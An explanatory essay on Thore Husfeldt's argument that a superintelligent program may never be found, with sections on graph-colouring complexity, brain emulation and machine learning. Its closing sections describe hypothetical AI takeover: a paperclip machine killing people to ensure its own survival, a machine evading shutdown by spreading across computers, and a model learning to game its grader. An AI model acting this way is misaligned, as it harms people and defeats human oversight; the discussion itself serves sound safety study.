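# Thore Husfeldt on AI Risk: A Theoretical Computer Scientist's View

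## Who Thore Husfeldt is and what his field studies

Thore Husfeldt is a professor of computer science at the IT University of Copenhagen and also has a post at Lund University in Sweden. He studies algorithms, the step-by-step procedures computers use to solve problems, and especially how many steps a problem requires. He wrote a Swedish-language essay, *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in Turing's Library"), on *Superintelligence* (2014), a book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a machine much smarter than people could be catastrophic for humanity. Husfeldt (2015) accepts most of Bostrom's reasoning but doubts that anyone will ever find a superintelligence, because there are too many possible programs to search through. He still thinks the question is worth researching.

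### Posts in Copenhagen and Lund

Husfeldt accepted a permanent position at the IT University of Copenhagen in June 2008 and kept his permanent position in Lund (Husfeldt, 2009). The IT University made him a full professor on 1 October 2019. In the university's interview *Newly appointed professor makes hard explanations easy*, he said that explanation is valuable in itself and gave the age of majority as an example. The law treats people as adults eighteen years after their birth, which is a simple algorithm. He said that a rule that also weighed maturity and intelligence might be more accurate, but that we do not want one for democratic reasons, because citizens must be able to ask for an explanation of every law that affects them. Students at both universities have given him teaching prizes.

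He is also a core researcher at Basic Algorithms Research Copenhagen (BARC), a centre that opened in September 2017 with 40 million Danish kroner from the VILLUM Investigator Programme. Mikkel Thorup of the University of Copenhagen heads it. Husfeldt joined the council of the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science in 2017 and was still listed as a member in its *Bulletin* (2025).

Much of his work is for the public. He has interviewed Thorup about digital contact tracing for the podcast *Cast IT* and explained the algorithms behind the dating app Tinder on Danish television. He discussed how language models affect university education in *GPT* (2023), an episode of the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions. In October 2026 BARC announced that he had co-authored recommendations on AI and theoretical computer science.

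### Colouring a graph

One of Husfeldt's results, on graph colouring, illustrates what his field does. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. Colouring a graph with $q$ colours means giving each vertex one of those colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. Exam timetabling is a problem of this kind, where the exams are vertices, an edge connects two exams that share a student, and the colours are time slots.

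Husfeldt (2015), in *Graph colouring algorithms*, starts with exhaustive search, which tries every possible answer in turn until it finds a valid one. There are $q^n$ ways to colour a graph with $n$ vertices using $q$ colours. He writes that the algorithm "has few redeeming qualities, other than its being correct". For 30 vertices and 4 colours, there are $4^{30}$ candidates, a little over $10^{18}$. Checking them all at a billion per second takes about 37 years.

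The difficulty is that the work grows exponentially, meaning that each added unit of size multiplies it by a fixed factor, here 4 for every new vertex. Small shortcuts barely help. Because the names of the colours are interchangeable, one can fix the colour of the first vertex in advance, but this only cuts the total work to a quarter. Even a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about five more vertices in the same time.

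Husfeldt, Andreas Björklund and Mikko Koivisto found a much faster algorithm, which needs about $2^n$ steps however many colours there are. It appeared in two preliminary papers in 2006 and then in their joint article "Set Partitioning via Inclusion–Exclusion" (2009). For many years before that, the best known method for finding the smallest sufficient number of colours took about $2.443^n$ steps. *The Algorithmic Complexity of Tree-Clique Width* (2021) calls the result by Husfeldt and his colleagues a breakthrough.

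The algorithm never looks at a colouring. It starts from the remark that the vertices of any one colour form an independent set, a set in which no two vertices share an edge. A graph therefore has a $q$-colouring exactly when some $q$ independent sets together cover all its vertices. (If two of the sets overlap, a vertex in both can take either colour.) For every subset $W$ of the vertex set $V$, let $g(W)$ be the number of non-empty independent sets inside $W$. Then $g(W)^q$ is the number of ways to pick $q$ of them in order, repeats allowed. The algorithm adds up these powers with alternating signs:

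$$\sum_{W \subseteq V} (-1)^{|V \setminus W|}\, g(W)^q$$

A selection of $q$ independent sets that leaves some vertex uncovered contributes to the term for every $W$ that contains all the selected sets. Half of those terms have a plus sign and half a minus, so its contributions cancel. A selection that covers the whole graph contributes only once, at $W = V$, with a plus sign. The sum therefore equals the number of covering selections, and the graph has a $q$-colouring exactly when that number is above zero. In *Invitation to Algorithmic Uses of Inclusion–Exclusion*, Husfeldt (2011) compares the procedure to a sieve that starts with a large heap of easily counted objects and sifts out the uninteresting ones through cancellation.

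For example, suppose a fourth vertex is attached to one corner of a triangle. The whole graph contains six non-empty independent sets, the four triples of vertices contain 3, 4, 4 and 5, the six pairs contain 2 or 3 each, and each single vertex contains 1. For three colours the sum, from the whole graph down to the single vertices, is $216 - 280 + 86 - 4 = 18$, so a colouring exists. For two colours it is $36 - 66 + 34 - 4 = 0$, because a triangle needs three colours.

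The sum has $2^n$ terms, one for each subset, so the algorithm needs to find all the values $g(W)$ quickly. It does this by filling in a table, smallest subsets first. To get $g(W)$, it picks any vertex $v$ in $W$ and adds two earlier entries plus one. The first entry is the count for $W$ without $v$, which covers the independent sets that avoid $v$. The second is the count for $W$ without $v$ and its neighbours, which covers the independent sets that contain $v$ and at least one other vertex. The extra one counts the set consisting of $v$ alone. For 30 vertices this takes about $2^{30}$ steps, roughly a billion, compared with $4^{30}$ for exhaustive search. The table also has about a billion entries, so the algorithm needs a lot of memory. Without the table, the same formula takes about $3^n$ steps.

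For four colours, more specialised methods had already reached $1.7504^n$ by 2004, and Yamano and Shibuya (2026), in *Faster Exact Algorithms for 3- and 4-Coloring*, lowered this to $1.6933^n$ with an algorithm that makes random choices. The strength of the 2006 result is that it applies to any number of colours. Zamir (2020), in *Breaking the $2^n$ barrier for 5-coloring and 6-coloring*, improved on $2^n$ for five and six colours. For seven or more, $2^n$ is still the best bound in the formally published literature, although recent preprints improve on it. Husfeldt has continued to work on the problem. The online publication list *Thore Husfeldt* contains at least 61 papers, including one from 2024 that asks whether $1.9999^n$ is possible, assuming an unproved conjecture in algebra holds.

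The table below shows how long each method would take for four colours at a billion steps a second, the speed Husfeldt assumes in his essay on Bostrom. It leaves out the polynomial factors, smaller multipliers that would lengthen every entry.

| Method | Steps | 30 vertices | 60 vertices | 90 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | $4^n$ | 37 years | $4 \times 10^{19}$ years | $5 \times 10^{37}$ years |
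| Inclusion–exclusion, no table | $3^n$ | 2.4 days | $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ years | $3 \times 10^{26}$ years |
| Inclusion–exclusion with table | $2^n$ | 1 second | 37 years | 39 billion years |
| Yamano and Shibuya | $1.6933^n$ | under 0.01 seconds | 15 hours | 12,000 years |

In Husfeldt's field, algorithms that beat exhaustive search usually still become impractical as the input grows. A clever idea can cut the running time from 37 years to a second, but doubling the number of vertices brings it back to 37 years. At 90 vertices, the faster algorithm would need almost three times the age of the universe.

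### P versus NP and the hardest instances

Whether a better algorithm could remove the exponential altogether is a case of the P versus NP question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Colouring belongs to NP because one pass over the edges verifies a colouring. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. Colouring with three or more colours is among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

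Even if they are right, an algorithm might take more than polynomial but less than exponential time, such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis rules this out for 3-satisfiability, the problem of setting $n$ true-or-false variables to meet a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant $c$ greater than 1 such that no algorithm solves every instance in fewer than $c^n$ steps. If it is true, the base of the exponential may keep falling, as it has for colouring, but it cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. The same limit would then apply to colouring.

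The Exponential Time Hypothesis may be false. OpenAI and Anthropic have released manuscripts that present subexponential algorithms for satisfiability. Other researchers were still examining them when Yamano and Shibuya wrote about them in November 2026. Such an algorithm would refute the hypothesis and also give subexponential algorithms for colouring. It would not by itself settle P versus NP, since a subexponential running time can still be far from polynomial.

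Both P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis concern the hardest instances of a problem. In Husfeldt's survey, a running time is a guarantee about the worst input of a given size, and he describes himself as "maximally pessimistic" about the input. Typical inputs can be much easier. The greedy algorithm for graph colouring goes through the vertices one at a time and gives each the first colour not used by its neighbours. On almost all random graphs, it uses roughly twice as many colours as necessary. But on some graphs with $n$ vertices that need only two colours, it uses $n/2$ if it takes the vertices in a bad order. For some large families of graphs, polynomial-time algorithms find the exact answer.

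If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm fails on some graphs, but we can't infer from this whether it fails on a particular graph. Husfeldt grants that many simple methods do well on the instances people meet in practice, but he thinks that "attempts at formalizing what this means are quixotic". In a footnote to his essay on Bostrom, he cites both hypotheses as formal versions of the claim that many innocent-looking problems are computationally hard.

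### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom writes about superintelligence, which Husfeldt describes as a hypothetical agent much smarter than the best human minds at every kind of thinking, including scientific creativity, common sense and social skill. Husfeldt notes that nobody agrees on how to define intelligence, and Bostrom himself admits that his book is speculative and probably wrong. But many of the arguments do not depend much on exactly what a superintelligence is or how it comes about, and Husfeldt is content without a rigorous definition.

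The book describes several routes, each of which extends existing research beyond human ability. Whole brain emulation would simulate a brain on a computer, neuron by neuron, in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Biological routes include brain implants and parents selecting sperm and egg cells for intelligence. Intelligence might also emerge from a network of simpler parts, as in the idea that the whole internet could become conscious. Another route is computer science itself, where Husfeldt's examples are machine learning, such as IBM's quiz-winning program Watson, and the older symbolic approach behind chess computers. In 2015 he judged that none of these techniques came near the intelligence of even a dunce, though he added that all of them were very new on a historical timescale.

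It follows almost from the definition that a superintelligence would be humanity's last invention. If it surpasses the best human minds at everything, it surpasses them at inventing too, and will make every later invention itself. This need not be bad news. The thesis also makes a separate, more alarming claim that unless people are extremely careful or lucky, the superintelligence will destroy them, or at least change the conditions of their lives in ways they do not want. That claim depends on how hard it is to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend, which Bostrom calls the control problem.

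Husfeldt describes some of the futures that Bostrom surveys. In one, self-improving machines turn the solar system's planets into solar-powered computers orbiting the sun. In others, people survive, perhaps as digital copies with a kind of immortality or like animals in a zoo. Every one of these futures would change human life about as much as farming or the Industrial Revolution did, though not all of them are grim. Husfeldt writes that now would be a good time to think about them, since people are already developing technology that could lead to them.

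Husfeldt has discussed these questions mainly with Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Häggström became known for his work in probability theory and later turned to existential risk, the risk of an event that could cause human extinction or permanently cripple humanity's future. He wrote a book on the subject, *Here Be Dragons* (2016), and both men took part in a programme on existential risk in Gothenburg in 2017. Häggström takes the danger from superintelligence seriously, and Husfeldt's reason for doubting that anyone will find a superintelligence did not persuade him.

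## Why a superintelligent program might never be found

Husfeldt's doubt is about the search. He grants that a superintelligent program exists, in the way an unwritten novel exists among all the possible sequences of letters, but he doesn't think this brings anyone closer to having one. His essay appeared in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift* in 2015, and he put an English version, "The Monster in the Library of Turing", on his blog. The argument has four premises:

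1. A mind consists in what a system does, whatever its material, so a program could be a mind. This view is called functionalism.
2. Some possible program is far more intelligent than any human brain.
3. No computer can find that program by exhaustive search.
4. Nobody knows another route to it that works, and machine learning looks like an unlikely one.

Husfeldt concludes that people may never find the program, even though it exists. Bostrom and Häggström also accept functionalism and the existence of such a program, and Häggström agrees that exhaustive search is hopeless. They disagree with Husfeldt about whether the program could be found another way.

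### From Borges's library to Turing's

The image of the library comes from "The Library of Babel", a 1941 story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. The story describes a library of every possible 410-page book in a 25-character alphabet. Each book has 1,312,000 characters, so there are $25^{1{,}312{,}000}$ books, a number with about 1.8 million digits. One of them contains *Hamlet*, and Husfeldt notes that a million others contain it with exactly one misprint. Almost all the rest are gibberish, and the librarians despair because they can't find anything worth reading.

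The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), adapted the story to biology. His Library of Mendel holds all possible DNA sequences up to a certain length, most of which would not produce a living thing. Husfeldt cites it as a forerunner of his own library. Dennett's book also describes a library of computer programs, although Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, credits Husfeldt with inventing this third kind of library. Dennett's "Library of Toshiba" contains every string of zeros and ones up to a megabyte long, and he imagines running each of them on his old Toshiba laptop. Most would do nothing. He used the idea against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that no algorithm could account for mathematical insight. Husfeldt added the supposition that one of the programs is a superintelligence and asked how long it would take to find.

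In Husfeldt's Library of Turing, the books contain code in Lisp, an early programming language for AI, and every room has a computer to run it. One worn book holds a program that prints "Hello, world!". The book beside it contains the nonsense "Etaoin shrdlu", which isn't a valid program. Eliza, a 1966 program that imitated conversation by turning people's remarks into questions, is further off, and IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri are somewhere beyond it.

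Every algorithm is somewhere in this library. If functionalism is true, a simulation of the neurochemical processes in a brain would be a mind, with experiences and a will, so some volume describes Einstein's brain. This program would respond to "What is 5 + 5?", "Do you like Brahms?" or "Prove the Riemann hypothesis!" as Einstein would have. The search argument depends only on the program's answers, because a program that answered like Einstein but felt nothing would be just as hard to find and just as useful.

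Husfeldt then argues that if no program were much better than Einstein's brain, evolution on one planet would have found, within a few million generations, roughly the best problem-solver that logic allows. He finds this idea unlikely and rather smug, so he concludes that the library probably contains a far more intelligent program, which he calls the monster.

### How far exhaustive search gets

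It may seem that finding the monster now takes only patience. Computers are good at dull, repetitive work, so an exhaustive search should reach the right program sooner or later. Husfeldt calls this a fallacy, and he shows why with the program that prints the greeting:

`(print "Hello, world!")`

It has 23 characters, and he allows 128 possibilities for each, so there are $128^{23}$ sequences of that length, or about $3 \times 10^{48}$. A computer that had tested a billion programs a second since the Big Bang, 14 billion years ago, would have tested about $4 \times 10^{26}$ by now. That covers all the programs of 12 characters, but only a sixth of the $128^{13}$ (about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$) programs of 13 characters, which is the length of `(print "Hello`.

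More hardware barely helps, because each extra character multiplies the work by 128. A million computers could search programs only about three characters longer. Finishing the search in the same time would take about $7 \times 10^{21}$ computers. A smaller alphabet doesn't change the conclusion either. With 50 characters instead of 128, a single computer would still need almost three trillion times the age of the universe. The estimate also assumes that each test takes one operation, which is generous because a real test has to run the program and judge what it does. A greeting is easy to recognise, but nobody has a test for superintelligence that a computer could apply in a billionth of a second.

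Husfeldt says the quantities are his whole point, in reply to the objection that the difficulty is merely quantitative because the search would eventually succeed. He adds that a person can accept functionalism and still be indifferent to the prospects of AI. Other complexity theorists treat quantities the same way. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that the gaps his field studies are so vast that they count as differences in kind, like the gap between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible one.

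### The path that evolution found

Husfeldt acknowledges that exhaustive search isn't the only way to find something in the library. Evolution has already produced one monster, the human brain, through hundreds of millions of years of mutation and selection in environments that favoured cognition. There must therefore be a path of gradual improvements through the library, which he calls a gradient, but nobody knows how to recognise it or follow it efficiently. AI researchers in the 1960s may have believed their symbolic programs were on this path, and if they were right, the field has since left it. Husfeldt wrote that the statistical methods that took over, such as machine learning, do not aim to build cognitive models, and that the trend "strikes me as an unlikely pathway".

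He also considers evolving an intelligence in simulated environments that reward thinking. He thinks this only moves the difficulty, because someone would then have to simulate whole environments and all the brains in them. He is pessimistic because many innocent-looking problems in his own field still have no known method better than exhaustive search, after a generation of serious research. "For most computational problems we don't know what to do," he writes. People have seen more of the library than their grandparents did, but he warns against concluding that they will soon have mapped all of it.

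Häggström answered on his blog in April 2015. He had already rebutted many critics of Bostrom, and he thought Husfeldt stood out for reading the book carefully and not attacking straw men. He agrees that geological time would be far too short for exhaustive search, and he writes that this would settle the matter if the library had no structure. But it must have some, or nobody could write useful programs. He compares the case with a book by William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, who tried to prove Darwinian evolution impossible. According to Häggström, Dembski's mathematics hid an assumption that the space of DNA sequences has no structure. Husfeldt doesn't assume this about programs, and he admits that better search methods may exist, but he doubts that anyone will find one good enough.

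Häggström said his intuition differed from Husfeldt's on that point. Evolution produced the human brain without foresight, which suggested to him that the landscape is navigable. People could imitate evolution and also use their own intelligence to make "clever macro-moves", which are larger jumps than mutation allows. He did not take a side between symbolic reasoning and machine learning. He saw a good chance, "or risk!", of superintelligence before the end of the century and perhaps much sooner.

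Evolution is strong evidence that a path to human-level intelligence exists. It is weaker evidence for a path beyond that level, and it doesn't show how quickly people could follow either path.

Häggström also thinks that P probably differs from NP, but he doesn't see why this should stop anyone from finding a superintelligent program. Dennett had made a similar point about chess. A computer could in principle play perfectly by working backwards from the end of every possible game, but there are far too many games. Even if no practical method for perfect play exists, the programs on Dennett's laptop still beat him every time. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. It is as hard as graph colouring in the worst case, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711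 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

In *P ?= NP*, Aaronson (2017) applies this directly to AI. To take over the world, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. A proof that P equals NP would not guarantee such robots either, because it would help only with problems whose answers a computer can check quickly.

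Husfeldt's pessimism still has some support. Aaronson warns that practical experience makes search look easier than it is, because people don't attempt searches they know to be hopeless. Cryptography also depends on problems that are hard in typical cases, not only in the worst case. But the hardness results don't establish that finding a superintelligence is like breaking a good cipher, as Husfeldt's argument requires, rather than like finding a good travelling salesman tour.

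### From a worm's brain to a human one

Whole brain emulation would avoid most of the search, since the program to copy already exists in people's heads. Bostrom writes that once researchers can automatically emulate small quantities of brain tissue, the remaining problem is scaling. Husfeldt answers, "Well, to me, scaling *is* the problem." Häggström found this a little misleading because, in an essay about exponential growth, it seems to imply that the resources needed to emulate a brain grow exponentially with its size. He expected them to grow in proportion to size or as a low power of it.

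Biologists have had a map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a transparent roundworm with 302 neurons, since the mid-1980s. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 285 million times as many. The table shows how this increase affects the amount of computation a simulation needs, under three assumptions about how that amount grows with the number of neurons, $n$.

| Cost grows as | Increase from worm to human | Doublings of computing power needed |
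|---|---|---|
| $n$ (linear) | $2.8 \times 10^{8}$ | 28 |
| $n^2$ (quadratic) | $8 \times 10^{16}$ | 56 |
| $2^n$ (exponential) | a number with 26 billion digits | 86 billion |

Better hardware can in principle make brain emulation possible if the computation required grows linearly or quadratically, whereas exponential growth would make it permanently impossible. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson similarly sees no reason why a computer couldn't simulate a brain, neuron by neuron if necessary, and adds that P≠NP is no argument against this.

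Husfeldt replied in the comments under Häggström's post that he was claiming neither that brain simulation takes exponential time nor that it is feasible. He had chosen the passage, which happened to be about brains, to show that Bostrom cares little about scaling. He then calculated that if the number of operations grows with the square of the number of neurons, one update of a brain with a billion neurons takes $10^{18}$ operations, so a hundred updates a second would require 100 billion computers. He added that the resulting Einstein might do no more than drool, "intellectually speaking", and that the traditional way of producing new brains is more pleasant.

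His figure for the number of neurons was too low. With 86 billion, the same calculation gives about 740 trillion computers. But the quadratic assumption makes a much bigger difference. Another reader pointed out that a neuron has only about a thousand connections, so an update should take about a thousand operations per neuron. That reduces the total to roughly nine million of Husfeldt's computers, or $10^{16}$ operations a second, and the Frontier supercomputer passed a hundred times that speed in 2022. Husfeldt conceded that he had no particular reason to assume quadratic time. He had wanted to show that a problem can be out of reach without being NP-hard.

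Häggström was right about the growth rate, and Husfeldt agreed. The remaining objection is mostly biological. Husfeldt said in the same exchange that nobody knew how to describe what a neuron does, let alone simulate it at one operation per clock cycle, and that someone would also have to work out how to slice up a brain.

### Machine learning since 2015

A reader who commented in Swedish on the same post raised a further difficulty. If a scanner shows which neurons are connected but not how strongly, someone has to choose the strengths, and finding good ones is a hard search problem. Training a network in machine learning means solving the same problem, and events in that field have tested Husfeldt's doubt about other routes.

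A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, a number with almost five billion digits and far larger than the number of books in Borges's library. Training usually starts from a random setting. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and works out whether increasing each weight slightly would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. After a million steps, it has tried only about a million of the possible settings.

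Mathematicians call the list of these billion slopes a gradient, the same word Husfeldt used for nature's path. The gradient gives a direction for improving any poor setting, whereas a failed guess in an exhaustive search gives no hint about where to look next. Computing the gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. A useful network needs only good weights, although finding the best ones is intractable in the worst case, and Gwern lists network training among the hard problems that people cite as barriers to AI. People have also made the larger jumps that Häggström expected by designing new kinds of network, which training then improves.

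One of the first comments under Häggström's post objected that AI researchers were moving to machine learning because it worked better. Judging machine learning by how well it works has turned out to be right. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks these systems complete half the time, where length is the working time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, mostly on software tasks.

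Even the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has now been proved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's language model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had guided the approach, but in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Husfeldt had used this proof as an example of something to request from a simulated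 Einstein, but that program had only to answer as Einstein would have, and Einstein never proved the hypothesis.

Husfeldt was therefore wrong to dismiss machine learning as a route to powerful AI. He was right that it does not aim to build cognitive models, but this has mattered much less than he expected. Its success doesn't contradict his arithmetic about exhaustive search, because training never tries to look at every program. The proof doesn't provide a general method for mathematics either. Aaronson had predicted that machines would overtake people but, if P differs from NP, would still have no general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery.

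Nobody knows yet whether this path leads all the way to superintelligence. Training follows the slope of a measured error or reward, and nobody has shown that the slope continues that far. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström now sees a substantial risk of an AI catastrophe within about a decade, but he still lists a severe technical obstacle among the ways it might not happen.

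## Controlling a superintelligence, and why to study it anyway

Husfeldt has doubts about finding a superintelligence, but he follows Bostrom closely in thinking that one would be very hard to control. He retells the fable that opens *Superintelligence*, in which some birds look for an owl chick to help them build nests without first considering that it will soon outgrow them and probably eat them. He also accepts Bostrom's more surprising claim that a perfectly obedient machine with no wishes of its own could be just as deadly as a natural predator like the owl.

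### The paperclip maker and the broom

Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips. It might turn everything into paperclips, including people. If its owner worded the order more carefully, the machine might start by raising its own intelligence, because a cleverer machine makes paperclips better, and convert the whole solar system into microprocessors. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, which means fulfilling an instruction to the letter in a way its author would reject. When the owner rewords the order to rule out one such outcome, the machine finds a subtler one.

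Husfeldt likes to think of the idea in terms of Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, whom Mickey Mouse plays in Disney's *Fantasia*. The apprentice orders an enchanted broom to fill a tub with water. The broom keeps fetching buckets long after the tub is full, and the apprentice would have drowned if the sorcerer hadn't returned. The broom meant no harm, but the apprentice's order wasn't precise enough. Husfeldt adds that a superintelligent broom would probably have killed the apprentice and thrown his body into the tub, because a body is 70 percent water and this would have been a quick and elegant way to finish the job. Telling the broom when to stop would have prevented the flood but not the killing.

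Husfeldt argues that every programmer and legislator knows the problem in these stories, even though the stories can look like games of deliberate misunderstanding. It is what makes programs hard to write and laws hard to draft. If people can misunderstand an instruction, they will. When England taxed houses by the number of their windows, for example, owners bricked up windows.

Husfeldt told the paperclip story again in *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* ("Should we fear artificial intelligence?"), an interview for his university's website (Arildsen, 2019). In this version, someone asks a computer to make a million paperclips as cheaply as possible. The computer can't do this if it doesn't exist, and people are the greatest threat to its existence. So unless someone has told it not to, it kills everyone before it makes the first paperclip. Husfeldt said that this AI need not even be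 particularly clever or malicious. The story doesn't require malice, but a machine would surely have to be very capable to kill everyone.

In the story, the computer's goal of surviving follows from its paperclip goal, as it would from almost any other, because it can't achieve anything if it no longer exists. This is an example of the Omohundro–Bostrom theory, which holds that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Chalmers University of Technology's *Studier i existentiell risk*, which describes a project Häggström led from 2017 to 2019, calls this pretty much the only theory available for predicting what such a machine would aim at. The project set out to examine the theory critically.

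### Rival developers, the plug and whose values

Part of the control problem is institutional. Husfeldt writes that if companies or armed forces compete to build a superintelligence, none has a motive to stop, because each fears losing the race. They may all continue even if they would all be safer stopping together. He adds that civilisation has an unimpressive record of preventing global harm when individuals can make quick gains.

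People often ask, "Why not just pull the plug?" Husfeldt answers that there may be no plug, since a superintelligence could foresee the attempt and spread its computation over many machines. He also asks who would decide to switch the machine off, since a developer who is ahead in a race has little reason to do so. Another idea is to keep the machine in a "box", with very few ways to influence the world. The Chalmers project also planned to study such methods, but its description suggests that they would probably work only briefly.

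Even if people agree on who may build the machine, they still have to write down their goals and values. Husfeldt notes that this problem is as old as philosophy. The values could be those of the species, of each individual or of our descendants. He asks whether the paperclip maker should make sure no children are killed, whether this includes the unborn, and whether it is in an alcoholic's interest to get alcohol.

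Bostrom considers leaving the details to the machine, which would work out what people want from a charitable reading of their flawed descriptions. Husfeldt finds such speculation entertaining and thought-provoking, but he argues that even if people agreed on laws that captured their values exactly, they would still have to motivate a vastly superior intellect to follow them. In a footnote he says he especially likes the idea of an AI that craves cryptographic puzzles whose answers people already know. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product is far harder, so people could reward the machine with answers. The arrangement would fail if the machine found a faster way to solve the puzzles or could force people to hand over the answers.

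Some futurists would welcome a superintelligence that made ethical decisions for us. Husfeldt replies that our future would then depend on it as the gorillas' future depends on us. Both species of gorilla are critically endangered, and he says we have one chance to make sure a superintelligence treats us as well as we treat them.

### When the machine understands the order

The paperclip maker and the broom cause disasters by taking orders literally. Today's language models seldom do this. Someone who asks one for a million cheap paperclips is likely to get advice about suppliers and the price of wire. People leave most of their conditions unspoken, and a model trained on huge amounts of human text has learned to fill in many of them.

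But a system can understand an aim without pursuing it. When Husfeldt asks about motivating a superior intellect, he assumes the machine knows what the laws mean. Training can also produce a model that understands an aim without pursuing it. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A model may learn to do what its users want or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the outputs which of these the model has learned.

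One possible test is to teach a model that its grader and its users want different things, then see which it serves. If a model has learned to please its grader, users can be vague, but the problem of exact wording has only moved to the developers. They still have to get the scoring right, because training follows the score as literally as the broom followed its order.

### A bet on a problem he cannot define

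Husfeldt writes that if his argument about search is correct, superintelligence deserves no more attention than an imminent alien invasion or demons from the bottom of the sea. But he admits that he may be wrong, and that he is betting the future of human civilisation on the hardness of a problem he can't define. He thinks his reasons are good, and better grounded in what we know about computation than Bostrom's extrapolations. If Bostrom is right, though, humanity will soon be dead unless it invests in Bostrom's research agenda. Husfeldt therefore suggests, comparing the choice to Pascal's wager, that it may be wise to take the risk seriously anyway.

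This is a large admission for a complexity theorist. Researchers can prove how well an algorithm performs on graph colouring because the problem is exactly defined, but they have no theorem on how hard it is to "find a superintelligent program" because that problem lacks such a definition.

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because belief costs little and the possible reward is infinite. For AI, let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody does the research, $r$ the fraction of that risk the research would remove, $L$ the loss and $C$ the cost of the research in the same units. The research is worth doing if

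$$p \cdot r \cdot L > C.$$

In Pascal's wager the stakes are infinite, so any probability above zero is enough to justify the bet. Human extinction is usually treated as a finite loss, but one so large that even a tiny $p$ can seem to justify the effort.

The standard objection is that this justifies far too much. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016) asks whether almost anything could become a global research priority if tiny or unknown probabilities are combined with terrible outcomes. Christian Munthe, a philosopher in Gothenburg, used his blog to criticise campaigns about small or very unclear risks, which led to an invitation to debate Häggström in Stockholm (Philosophical Comment, *New paper on precaution and existential risk online for free reading*, 2016). The objection applies to Husfeldt's own examples, because alien invaders might also kill everyone, and nobody can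 prove that the probability of an invasion is zero. The research might also do harm, for instance by helping someone build the machine sooner, and if all the probabilities are tiny guesses, the calculation can come out for or against doing it.

People who worry about AI usually reply that the probability isn't tiny. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means eight expected deaths, while a one-in-a-hundred chance means 80 million. At one in a hundred, research is an ordinary precaution, like buying insurance, and the case for it doesn't depend on Pascal's argument. Häggström, who puts the risk far above the tiny probabilities in the objection, complains that several science professors he has met had trouble distinguishing "there is a risk that X happens" from "X will happen".

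The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors break the argument for AI risk into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Husfeldt doubts the first. Someone who gives the first premise only a 2 percent chance and the second 50 percent still ends up with a 1 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. Husfeldt has not given figures of his own.

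Häggström (2017), in *On Tegmark's Life 3.0*, also asks what evidence there is that a breakthrough is not close. He draws on an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that experts often cite how hard their work is and how little they know about building a general AI, but could probably say the same a year before someone succeeded. This is a good reason to distrust very low estimates, though it doesn't justify high ones. Machine learning's progress since 2015 is stronger evidence, and it makes a tiny probability hard to defend.

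### Research worth doing either way

Much of the case for the research doesn't depend on the wager, because Husfeldt thinks several of Bostrom's questions are worth studying even if superintelligence remains fiction. One is how to codify human values. Algorithms already choose people's news, set their insurance premiums and filter their friends and possible spouses. Husfeldt thinks it is valid to ask how to make these decisions agree with human values, whether a programmer at Google or a hypothetical superintelligence wrote the algorithm.

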